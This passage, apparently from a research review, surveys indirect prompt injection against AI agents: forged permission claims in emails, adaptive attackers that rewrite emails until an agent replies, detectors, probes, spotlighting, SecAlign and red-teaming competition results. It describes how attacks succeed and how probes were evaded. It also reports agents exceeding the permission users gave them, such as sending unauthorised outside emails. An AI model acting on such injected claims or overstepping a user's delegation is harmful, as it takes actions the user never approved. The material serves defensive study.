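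| Information type | A diagnosis | A refund payment |
| Transmission principle | The patient's consent | The department head's approval |

An attacker can lie about any row. The false approval misstates the transmission principle, a false address for Ruth misstates the recipient, and a "provisional booking" that charges a non-refundable deposit misstates the type of action.

An agent can have correct values for all five and still not know whether the action is right. In Nissenbaum's theory, people also judge the norms themselves by the interests they affect, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian see this as a second opening for attackers. The sender of an email doesn't have to claim that the user gave permission. The sender might instead ask the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client is waiting and the user could lose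 the account. If that is true, the user might want the agent to confirm.

The theorem doesn't depend on this theory, since it holds for any two states that look the same. A designer can use the parameters as a checklist to identify which ones the agent verifies and which it takes on trust. The agent can't use them to determine whether a particular claim is true.

### Emails that differ in one clause

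For their largest test, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model generate 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair had nearly the same length, tone and content. The attack version included a clause claiming that someone had already cleared the user's assistant to act, for instance under a finance department's standing procedure. The benign version replaced this clause with a neutral invitation to have the assistant reply. The model's instructions ruled out familiar attack phrases and required both versions to mention an assistant or an automated reply, so that a detector couldn't rely on those words.

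Two existing detectors had AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) scores of 0.43 and 0.59 on these emails. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign item, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, so the detector that scored 0.43 tended to rate the benign emails as slightly more suspicious than the attacks. These scores measure detection of false claims of permission, and are weak evidence of how well detectors recognise injections that contain open commands.

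The pairs are not ties, though, because the user's request also changed between the two versions. The user asked only for something like a summary in the attack version, but asked the assistant to deal with follow-ups and send confirmations in the benign one. An agent that sent email only when its user had asked for that would have been right both times. A detector that reads the email without the request lacks the most useful evidence. The two emails also contain different words, so a detector trained on such pairs might learn to flag claims of prior clearance. It would then flag true claims too, and the theorem's trade-off would return.

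Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also compared an ordinary model with one trained using SecAlign, a method that teaches a model to follow the user's instruction over an injected one. They conclude that this kind of safety training may make agents both less useful and less secure when the right action depends on context. Agents may become less useful because a model that has learned to ignore requests in tool results may also ignore those the user wanted it to handle. The training might also fail to improve security, because a false statement of permission contains no instruction for the model to ignore. That doesn't explain why security would get worse, so the result needs to be repeated on other models before anyone treats it as a general effect of the training.

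### Emails that adapt to the agent

A fixed set of emails tests an agent only against an attacker who doesn't learn from failure. To test agents against an attacker who does, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took 150 scenarios in which the user hadn't authorised the agent to send anything. One model rewrote the attack email until the target agent sent a reply, up to a limit of 15 attempts, while another model judged each attempt and suggested improvements. They repeated this process in three separate runs for each scenario.

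Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, served as both attacker and target. The original, fixed emails had succeeded 0.67% of the time, but with rewriting the attack succeeded in 145 of the 150 scenarios, or 96.7%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a scenario counted as a success for the attacker if any of up to 45 emails worked. But the extra attempts weren't the main reason for the increase, since the attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases. The best emails also worked on other models without further changes. The attack's success rate rose from 8.0% to 63.3% on GPT-5.4, from 32.7% to 89.3% on GPT-5.2, and from 49.7% to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

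Successful emails usually made the permission appear to come from the user rather than the sender. In one scenario, the target model warned that the original email's claim of permission was unverified. After the email was rewritten, the model treated a forged statement inside it as something the user had "explicitly" written. The model partly failed to track provenance, since the whole email came from someone else. But the evidence it had may also have fit an honest email equally well, because the user might have written the quoted words and the model had no tool for searching the user's sent mail. Such a search could have exposed the forgery.

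The set-up made the target easier to attack than some real assistants would be. Its system prompt told it to send email whenever it judged this appropriate, without asking the user first. The 96.7% figure therefore applies to an agent that has to judge such claims alone, and doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed against an assistant that asks for confirmation before sending anything.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried a second kind of attack, in which the email could appeal to the user's interests but couldn't invent permission. These emails rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, but the attacking model often broke the rule and invented permission, so the researchers treat this result as a source of examples, not as a reliable measurement. Some of those examples do show the agent acting after pressure that included no false claim about what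 the user had agreed to.

### How permission spreads without an attacker

Agents also misjudge the limits of their permission when everyone is honest. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 300 conversations that GPT-5 generated and people checked. In each one, a user lets the agent handle a certain kind of request from a colleague, without saying what the permission excludes. The colleague later asks for something beyond it, such as approving an expense when the user had mentioned only reports, and the agent should ask the user.

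Some agents received this request immediately after the user gave permission. Others first received one to ten requests that the permission covered. The table shows the share of cases where the agent carried out the request that exceeded the permission.

| Model | Without earlier requests | With earlier requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
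| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The agents still carried out more than 90% of the permitted requests in both conditions, so the earlier requests hadn't simply made them reluctant to act. The data was built to test for the opposite effect, in which a run of routine approvals leads the agent to overstep. Here the models seem to have learned from the routine what the permission was for. But all of the history was genuine, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who could shape the early exchanges might use them to set up a later request.

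Some of the "wrong" answers are debatable. In one conversation, the user tells the agent to "make or update tasks" whenever a colleague asks. The colleague then asks it to mark a task as high priority. The test counts this as going too far, though many people would call it an update. In 82 of the 300 conversations, the final request was, like this one, low-risk and closely related to the user's instructions, so the error rates partly measure disagreement about what the user meant.

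Another experiment put two requests in the same email thread. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the 100 scenarios, and people checked them. In one, a paralegal asks a lawyer's assistant to update the status of a case, which the lawyer has allowed. The paralegal also asks it to tell an outside law firm that the contract wording is acceptable, which the lawyer has not allowed. The models sometimes treated permission for the first request as permission for the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the unauthorised outside email 6% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and GPT-5.2 65%.

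When the user added that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 12% for GPT-5.2. The extra sentence gave the agents trustworthy information about what the user wanted. Developers can prevent many such mistakes by getting users to state their limits, though GPT-5.2 sometimes ignored a stated limit.

### Checking the claim

An agent can sometimes test a claim against other evidence it has. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 320 attacks on tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads. For example, a user asks the agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and an attacker adds a note to the bill requesting a second payment as a service charge. The paper's auditor, also called ARGUS, traces each proposed action back to the passages that support it. It sets aside passages that look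 out of place, then allows the action only if it fits the user's request and the remaining text justifies it. This cut the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, and the agent still completed 87.5% of the tasks when there was no attack.

Since ARGUS had no outside record of the truth, the result suggests that many of these attacks left clues that distinguished them from honest messages. But the attack-free tasks leave out the added text, so they don't test whether ARGUS would also block a bill with a genuine service charge. The theorem predicts that it would if the genuine note looked the same as the false one.

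When the text doesn't show whether a message is honest, the agent needs evidence the attacker can't control. Proof of who sent the message isn't enough. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an agent that asks another to refund $120 and claims that a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for the order. A digital signature can prove which agent sent the request, but that agent could have made up the approval and signed the request anyway.

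In Ghosh's protocol, a separate service logs tool calls and human approvals, and the sending agent can't write to that log. The agent attaches the relevant records to its message, and the receiver checks them and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. The receiver never marks a claim as proven on the agent's word alone. Of 712 false messages, the protocol accepted 10, rejected 626 and let 76 through with a warning that a claim was unproven. A standard protocol for messages between agents accepted all 712.

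All 10 errors involved genuine but outdated records. For example, a sender cited a passing run of software tests, but someone had since changed the code and the tests had failed. An approval that the department head later withdrew would cause the same problem. A record can prove that an event happened, but not that nothing has changed since, and the sender chooses which records to show. The protocol also depends on the recording service not falsifying records, so it shifts trust to a component that the attacker is less likely to control.

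Many claims have no such record. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, studied agents choosing between two software packages, where one publisher's description falsely stated that the rival package was no longer maintained. One vulnerable model chose that publisher's package in all 72 test pairs. It still did so in all 72 when the system labelled each description as its publisher's own statement, and in 69 when the package carried a valid signature. The attack never worked on some models and almost always worked on others.

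Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a publisher is entitled to make a claim, not whether the claim is true. Publishers may describe their own packages but not a rival's, and the registry already records who owns each package. Using this check to decide when to step in stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. The theorem's trade-off remains, because the check would also discard a true warning about an abandoned rival, but honest descriptions rarely contain such warnings, so little is lost. The check can't catch publishers who lie about their own packages.

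The remaining option is to ask the user. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) sets out conditions for doing this safely. Trusted code, not the agent, should describe the exact action to the user, and any explanation from the agent should be clearly marked as untrusted. Each approval should expire and should work only once and only for that action. These conditions stop an attacker from getting approval for one payment and then making another, but the user may still not know whether the department head approved the refund. Unless users who don't know call the department head to check, they can't tell an honest message from an attack any better than the agent can.

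## Detectors that screen tool results

The trade-off between obeying attackers and refusing honest senders is unavoidable only when their messages look exactly alike. Many attacks contain clues, such as orders to an AI assistant in a calendar entry. A detector uses those clues to stop poisoned text before the agent's model reads it. Detectors are the easiest defence to install, because developers don't have to change the agent or its model. The best recent ones catch most standard attacks on simulated agents, but success on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict success on another. When attacks are rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than caught attacks.

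### From a score to a decision

A detector runs between the agent's tools and its model. It gives each tool result a score, usually between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning the text looks more like an attack. The operator sets a threshold, often 0.5. If the score is below the threshold, the agent's code adds the result to the context as usual. Otherwise the code drops the result, or stops the task and asks a person.

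The simplest detectors search for known phrases. Munirathinam built such a detector and, in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), tested it on three public collections of attacks. It caught about 92% of attacks that openly told a model to ignore its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones. Most other detectors are small language models fine-tuned on examples of attacks and harmless text.

A third option is to ask a general-purpose model, known as a judge, whether a result contains an attack. The judge's accuracy depends heavily on how the question is worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tried four wordings with the same model. With one wording, the model caught 11% of indirect injections with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. With another, it caught 93%, but its false-positive rate was 18.9%.

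Raising a detector's threshold also reduces false alarms but lets more poisoned results through. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran PIGuard, a small detector from 2025, on tool results from AgentDojo. At the default threshold, it caught 73.1% of the poisoned results but flagged 20% of the benign ones. When Liu raised the threshold until it flagged only 1% of the benign results, it caught 2.1% of the poisoned ones.

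Detection fell so far because PIGuard gave some harmless results its highest scores. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password. The password tool returns `{'message': 'Password updated.'}`, which PIGuard scored 1.00. A threshold high enough to let such results through also lets through almost every attack.

### Fifteen detectors and two judges

To test detectors fairly, Liu needed tool results that were realistic and certain to be benign. AgentDojo includes a correct sequence of tool calls for each of its user tasks. Liu ran those calls without a language model or planted attacks, which produced 339 benign results from 97 tasks.

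Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again, and counted any result that differed from its clean version as poisoned. Searching for the attack's exact words would have missed many poisoned results, because AgentDojo adds line breaks to long text when it formats a result. The main AgentDojo test had 432 poisoned results and 585 benign ones.

Liu repeated the procedure on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Its 675 tasks produced 1,533 benign results. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu inserted some from another benchmark, InjecAgent, into product names, which an outside seller could plausibly write. This produced 584 poisoned results. A third test used 2,435 poisoned and 1,200 benign items from BIPIA, a benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

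The fifteen detectors dated from 2023 to 2026. Liu also tested two judges, which received the user's request along with each tool result. The table shows seven of the detectors and both judges. Its last three columns give the share of poisoned items caught when the threshold allowed a 1% false-positive rate on the same benchmark.

| Detector | Benign AgentDojo results flagged at default | AgentDojo tasks stopped at default | Caught: AgentDojo | Caught: τ-bench | Caught: BIPIA |
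|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
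| Judge (Llama 3.1 8B) | not reported | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5 7B) | not reported | not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |

PIGuard had the best score on BIPIA but one of the worst on AgentDojo. A team that chose its detector by BIPIA scores would have picked one that stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo's attack-free tasks, because one flagged result is enough to stop a task.

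Across all fifteen detectors, the rank correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench it was 0.28. Neither figure was statistically significant, but with so few detectors, a moderate relationship remains possible. False-positive rates were more predictable, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks, so a team can learn something useful by running a detector on ordinary tool results before deploying it.

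These detection rates are probably higher than a real deployment would achieve. Liu chose each 1% threshold using the same benign items used in the test, whereas an operator has to choose one in advance. The attacks were also fixed texts, but an attacker can download many of these detectors for free and rewrite a message until it passes. Defences in general do much worse against attackers who adapt. AgentDojo's attacks are all requests for actions, so they don't test false claims of approval, which other detectors have recognised at rates close to chance.

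### The role of training data

PIGuard's developers published its training data, and Liu found 1,116 BIPIA items in it. None of the attacks in Liu's test were among them, but the test attacks came from the same source as the training attacks and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables. PIGuard's 95.1% therefore measures its performance on material very similar to its training data.

PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but only as short prompts and not inside tool results. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results carrying an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those carrying an attack absent from it. Training on an attack's wording therefore didn't help PIGuard detect the attack when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

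Horizon-Labs, whose developers trained it on documents and tool results with instructions planted in them, led both agent benchmarks. Liu found no attacks from any of the benchmarks in the training data examined, but could audit only two detectors, and only for exact copies. Liu concludes that the form of the training examples matters more than the particular attacks. The PIGuard comparison supports this, but it includes only nine unseen attacks.

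Formatting also affected the scores. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo results, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate hardly changed. Removing the field names helped little at the stricter threshold, where PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of attacks.

Detectors also differed in the kinds of attack they missed. Some BIPIA attacks are instructions to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these, but no other detector or judge caught more than 39%. The Qwen judge caught 1% of the attacks that changed how the model answered the user's own question. Liu had asked the judges to look for unrequested actions or tasks, so they might have caught more attacks if asked a broader question, perhaps with more false alarms.

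### When attacks are rare

When most tool results are harmless, most of the results a detector flags can be false alarms, a problem that doesn't show up in a test set with hundreds of attacks. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 results, one in 1,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches 82.2% of the poisoned results and flags 1% of the benign ones. The detector would flag about 82 poisoned results and 999 benign ones.

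| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| Benign | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 82 of the 1,081 alarms are real, or about one in thirteen. In general, if a share $r$ of results is poisoned, the detector catches a share $d$ of them, and its false-positive rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{r\,d}{r\,d+(1-r)\,f}.$$

For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.08%.

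The example combines Horizon-Labs' detection rate on AgentDojo with a hypothetical 1% false-positive rate to show the effect of false alarms when attacks are rare. At its default threshold, Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 benign AgentDojo results and 0.7% of the benign τ-bench results.

If the 339 benign results were independent samples, a detector with a true false-positive rate of almost 0.9% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the minimum number of independent benign cases needed to set a threshold with a given level of confidence. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 5% needs 59 cases. The same formula gives 299 cases for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit.

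A larger share of alarms are correct where attacks are more common. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports a scan that flagged 2,030 of 196,682 resumes, about 1%, for hidden injections. At that rate, the detector in the example would catch 822 attacks per 100,000 results and raise 990 false alarms.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of items screened in a task. As Gao points out, a 5% chance of a false alarm on each item becomes a 40% chance of at least one over ten items, if the errors are independent. At 1% per item, it is still nearly 10%. Some operators therefore send flagged results to a slower, more accurate check instead of dropping them. A false alarm then delays the task and uses more computing power, but it stops the task only if the second check makes the same mistake.

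### The defence trilemma

Another way to avoid dropping results is to rewrite them, so that the agent receives a safe version of the text. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on such rewriters. They consider a program that changes a prompt before the model reads it, and three properties that a designer might want:

- Similar prompts get similar rewrites, which mathematicians call continuity.
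- Safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- Every rewritten prompt is safe.

No rewriter can have all three if the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece, and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

To see why, suppose that every prompt is a point on a line from 0 to 1, where its position measures how harmful the model's response would be and anything below 0.5 is safe. The rewriter has to leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Since nearby prompts must get nearby rewrites, it has to leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 isn't safe, so at least one prompt is still unsafe after rewriting.

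The full proof makes the same argument for any connected space. The set of safe prompts doesn't include all of its boundary. A continuous rewriter that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave the prompts on that boundary unchanged, because there are safe prompts arbitrarily close to them. The proof assistant Lean has checked the argument.

The result is weaker than it may sound. In the simple case, a rewriter could move every prompt above 0.5 to exactly 0.5. It would be continuous, leave safe prompts unchanged, and keep every response at or below the harm threshold. Bhatt and colleagues accept that the failure is harmless if the model responds harmlessly at the threshold, for example with a polite refusal.

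They also prove a stronger result, that some prompts remain strictly above the threshold. This requires harm to rise more steeply near the edge than the rewriter can reduce it, so whether the result applies depends on the model and the rewriter. To test it, they scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to 82 kinds of prompt, 66 of which were above the threshold. They then simulated rewriters moving prompts around this map, without rewriting any real text. With a smooth rewriter designed to meet the steepness condition, the theorem correctly predicted that three kinds of prompt would stay unsafe. But rewriters that were free to jump left no prompts above the threshold once they could move them far enough.

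Real prompts are strings of tokens, with no continuous path from one to the next, so Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets. If a rewriter leaves safe prompts alone and makes every other prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Designers often want this. A rewriter that deleted the contractor's added line from the budget notes would produce the same text as notes without the line. The lost information matters mainly to investigators, who would need a copy of the original.

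The trilemma doesn't cover Liu's detectors, because a threshold creates a jump. The agent's code may pass one result and drop another that is almost identical. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exempt hard classifiers, systems that reject prompts, checks on the model's output, human review, and changes to the model's training or architecture.

### Probes of internal states

Probes, the simple classifiers that researchers have used to study how models represent roles, can also act as detectors. A probe uses vectors that the agent's model already produces, so it adds very little computation. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs probes on tool results in many of its products.

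In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open models to recognise when the latest tool result contained an attack. They tested the probes on AgentDojo tasks in which the application, the style of attack and the system prompt were all new. The AUROC scores, which measure how reliably a detector ranks attacks above benign items, ranged from 0.934 to 0.979.

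However, Kale and Vishwanath reached scores of 0.91 to 0.98 without the model's vectors, using seven facts about the conversation, such as the number of messages so far and the length of the latest tool result. AgentDojo's attacks arrive at predictable points and make results longer, so these facts are enough to detect them. Testing on new attacks doesn't reveal that a detector relies on such facts if the new attacks follow the same pattern.

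Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment in an attack-free run, and with a harmless notice in the same formatting. In applications from the training data, ordinary probes flagged a median of 80% of the attack-free moments and 98% of the harmless notices as attacks. Adding such cases to the training data cut these figures to 17% and 11%. At a stricter threshold, the retrained probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, although this fell to 82% in new applications.

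If an operator sends every flagged result to a second check, retraining the probes could greatly reduce the number of those checks. If 1% of results were poisoned, the ordinary probes would flag about 315,000 of every million results at the default threshold, and the retrained probes would flag about 74,000.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found a similar shortcut in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, which studied a model that reads screenshots. Their probe separated screens with an attack banner from clean screens almost perfectly (AUC 0.998). When they replaced the attack's words with gibberish, the probe couldn't distinguish the attack banner from the gibberish one (AUC 0.489). The test covered one model and 20 attacks, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

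Fomin trained probes on 18 datasets, leaving out one at a time for testing. The overall score fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when the probe had seen nothing from the test dataset. Results also varied widely between models, with a probe on one model catching 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks and a probe on another catching none.

A detector can also have a high ranking score yet fail at the threshold an operator would use. Gao used a probe to predict whether a small model would carry out an injected instruction. The probe's ranking score was 0.922, but at a threshold chosen beforehand to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the model carried out the instruction. The test was strict, because each case covered ten attempts and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted. It also had slightly fewer cases than Gao had planned.

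Gao also points out that the model computes its vectors from its input, so a probe may find a clue more easily or with less compute, but it can't supply one that the input lacks.

Attackers can target probes too. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes an attack on a probe in which the attacker has full access to the model. Adding an optimised string to the injected text cut the share of injections the probe caught from 100% to 48%, at a 5% false-positive rate, and the model still obeyed the injection. The string had little effect on a separate text detector, so an attacker might need to fool both if an operator ran them together.

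Recognising an attack is also different from recognising an agent's mistake. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on attack-free runs to identify incorrect tool calls, then tested them under attack. In the worst case, the probe scored 0.431, while a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its tool call scored 0.758. The difference was statistically clear for only one of three models and one type of attack.

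Dong and colleagues found that a model may obey an attack even when its vectors clearly indicate one. To change the model's behaviour, they had software start its reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions whenever the probe's score was high. On Qwen3.5-27B, this cut the attack success rate from 34.6% to 0%, while the share of attack-free tasks completed fell from 92.4% to 89.7%. A plain reminder after every tool result cut the attack success rate to 0.1% on the same model. The probe's advantage over the reminder was larger on the smaller Qwen3-8B, where attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time with no defence, 18.2% with the reminder and 2.9% with the probe-triggered warning.

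## Training models to separate instructions from data

A simple reminder after each tool result made some models much less likely to obey attacks, even without a detector. Developers can go further by changing how untrusted text looks to the model, or by training the model to disregard instructions in it. As a result, the newest models resist most known attacks. But the developers who publish the lowest attack success rates also report that a persistent attacker still succeeds in some scenarios.

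### Marking the text

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, alters each tool result before the model reads it. The agent's code makes the alteration, and the system prompt tells the model never to follow instructions in text altered this way. There are three versions:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text. The code can choose a new random marker each time, so an attacker can't write the closing marker in advance and continue outside it.
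- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words. The contractor's line in the budget notes might become `email^the^contracts^to^this^address`, so the model sees the signal throughout the text and not only at the edges.
- Encoding rewrites the text in a code such as Base64, which turns "Send" into `U2VuZA==`. The result no longer looks like an instruction, but only a model that decodes well can use it.

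The code guarantees that the marks are present, but not that the model will act on them. If the model can decode the notes to find Ruth's address, it can also decode the contractor's line.

A simpler technique, sandwich prompting, repeats the user's request after the tool result. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that such methods are easy to add to existing agents but generally rely on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee. PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* that Microsoft still uses spotlighting alongside other defences.

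### Ranking the sources

OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. It ranks sources of text by authority, with the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results. Developers then train the model on examples of two situations.

In the first case, the instructions are compatible. For example, a shop's system prompt tells the model to answer questions about the shop's products, and a customer asks for an answer in French. Training rewards the model for following both instructions.

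In the second kind of example, the instructions conflict. The customer asks for supplier prices that the system prompt says to keep private, and training rewards the model for refusing. When a tool result contains a planted instruction, training rewards the answer the model would have given without it.

A ranking settles conflicts, but a false address for Ruth doesn't conflict with the user's request. The ranking also doesn't determine how much authority a user has passed on. If the user asks the agent to work through a colleague's to-do list, the list's instructions carry some of the user's authority, and the model has to judge which ones the user meant it to follow.

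### Training on pairs of answers

SecAlign, also from 2024, trains a model on its possible mistakes as well as on correct answers:

1. Take an ordinary training example that has a request and some data, such as a request to summarise an article.
2. Insert an unrelated instruction into the data.
3. Pair two answers. The preferred one, $y^{+}$, summarises the article, and the rejected one, $y^{-}$, obeys the inserted instruction.
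4. Adjust the model's weights to make $y^{+}$ more likely and $y^{-}$ less likely.

The last step uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the request together with the poisoned data, $\pi$ gives the probabilities from the model in training, and $\pi_0$ gives those from a frozen copy of the original model. $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model.

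At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the preferred answer's probability and divides the rejected answer's probability by 100, then with $\beta$ set to 1 the bracket becomes $\log 200$, or about 5.3, and the loss falls to 0.005.

Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers would only raise the first ratio. The second ratio lets SecAlign directly reduce the model's tendency to obey the injection. But the loss is computed only on the pairs in the training set, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore an injection phrased differently. The method also doesn't help with a false approval, because it contains no instruction for the model to ignore.

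### Changing the model itself

Other designs build the distinction into the network by giving the same word a different embedding depending on its source. A designer can add a learned vector to the embedding of every token from a tool result, or rotate that embedding by a fixed angle. In two dimensions, a quarter turn changes the vector (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The word "email" would then enter the network as (3, 1) when it comes from the user and as (−1, 3) when it comes from the contractor. The code applies the rotation according to the text's source, so nothing the contractor writes can prevent it.

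This gives the model a clear signal at every word, which may make training more effective. As with any provenance tag, though, the model still has to learn to treat instructions and data differently.

Restricted attention goes further by preventing some positions from receiving information from others. Its effect depends on which positions the designer blocks. In most language models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the notes already can't affect how the model processes a request that comes before them. An attention mask could also protect a request repeated after the notes, or stop one document from affecting how the model processes another.

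The notes can still influence the model's tool calls unless the mask also covers the position where the model writes those calls, but a mask that does this prevents the agent from using Ruth's address.

| Method | What code or architecture enforces | What the model has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks on all untrusted text | To ignore instructions in marked text |
| Instruction hierarchy | A role for each message, if outsiders can't forge the markers | To obey the higher-ranked source |
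| SecAlign | Separate places for the request and the data, under the same condition | To answer the request and ignore instructions in the data |
| Separate embeddings | Different starting vectors for the same word | What the difference means for its tool calls |
| Attention mask that lets tool calls use the data | Protection for certain positions only | To resist attacks at the remaining positions |
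| Attention mask that hides the data from tool calls | No influence from the data on those calls | Nothing, but the agent can't use the data |

Only the approach in the last row comes with a guarantee about tool calls. For all the others, the model's failure rate has to be measured.

### Public competitions

Some of the largest measurements come from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public red-teaming competitions, in which people try to make models misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break specific policies. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attempts to extract confidential information had an average success rate of 29.8% when the attack arrived through third-party content and 7.8% when the attacker typed it directly.

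The organisers then replayed a selection of the attacks. One query broke 20% to 60% of the policies, depending on the model, and ten queries broke nearly all of them for most models. But by July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting the benchmark built from this challenge because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a later competition that covered only indirect prompt injection. In it, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, in 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and computer use. To succeed, an attacker had to manipulate the agent and keep the user from noticing. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

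The 3% figure is an average over people of very different skill and includes their early failures, so it is weak evidence of what the best attackers can do. Dziemian and colleagues also released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open model, but on none of the closed models, which shows that attacks that work on one model don't always work on others.

Gray Swan now repeats the competition regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between the end of 2025 and August 2026, with attackers trying to cause irreversible harm such as data theft, data destruction or unintended payments.

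### How current models score

Gray Swan used these rounds to build a benchmark of attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. An attack succeeds if the agent takes the harmful action. The card's table shows the estimated chance of at least one success within a given number of attempts.

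| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Nearly all of Fable 5.1's failures came when it operated a computer through the screen, where its failure rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. Among models from other companies, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the rest fell between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, so some may have had extra safeguards running.

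OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports an 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts on 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure and Anthropic's 1.0% can't be used to rank the two companies, because the tests used different attacks and different safeguards. OpenAI's model ran with its safeguards on, whereas Anthropic's ran without its defences against injection but with filters that passed some requests to an older model.

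Test details such as the attack set and safeguards can change a score considerably. In July, Anthropic reported a 15-attempt attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5, using 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and no extra safeguards. By September, the rate was 4.8% on a larger set of attacks and with filters running.

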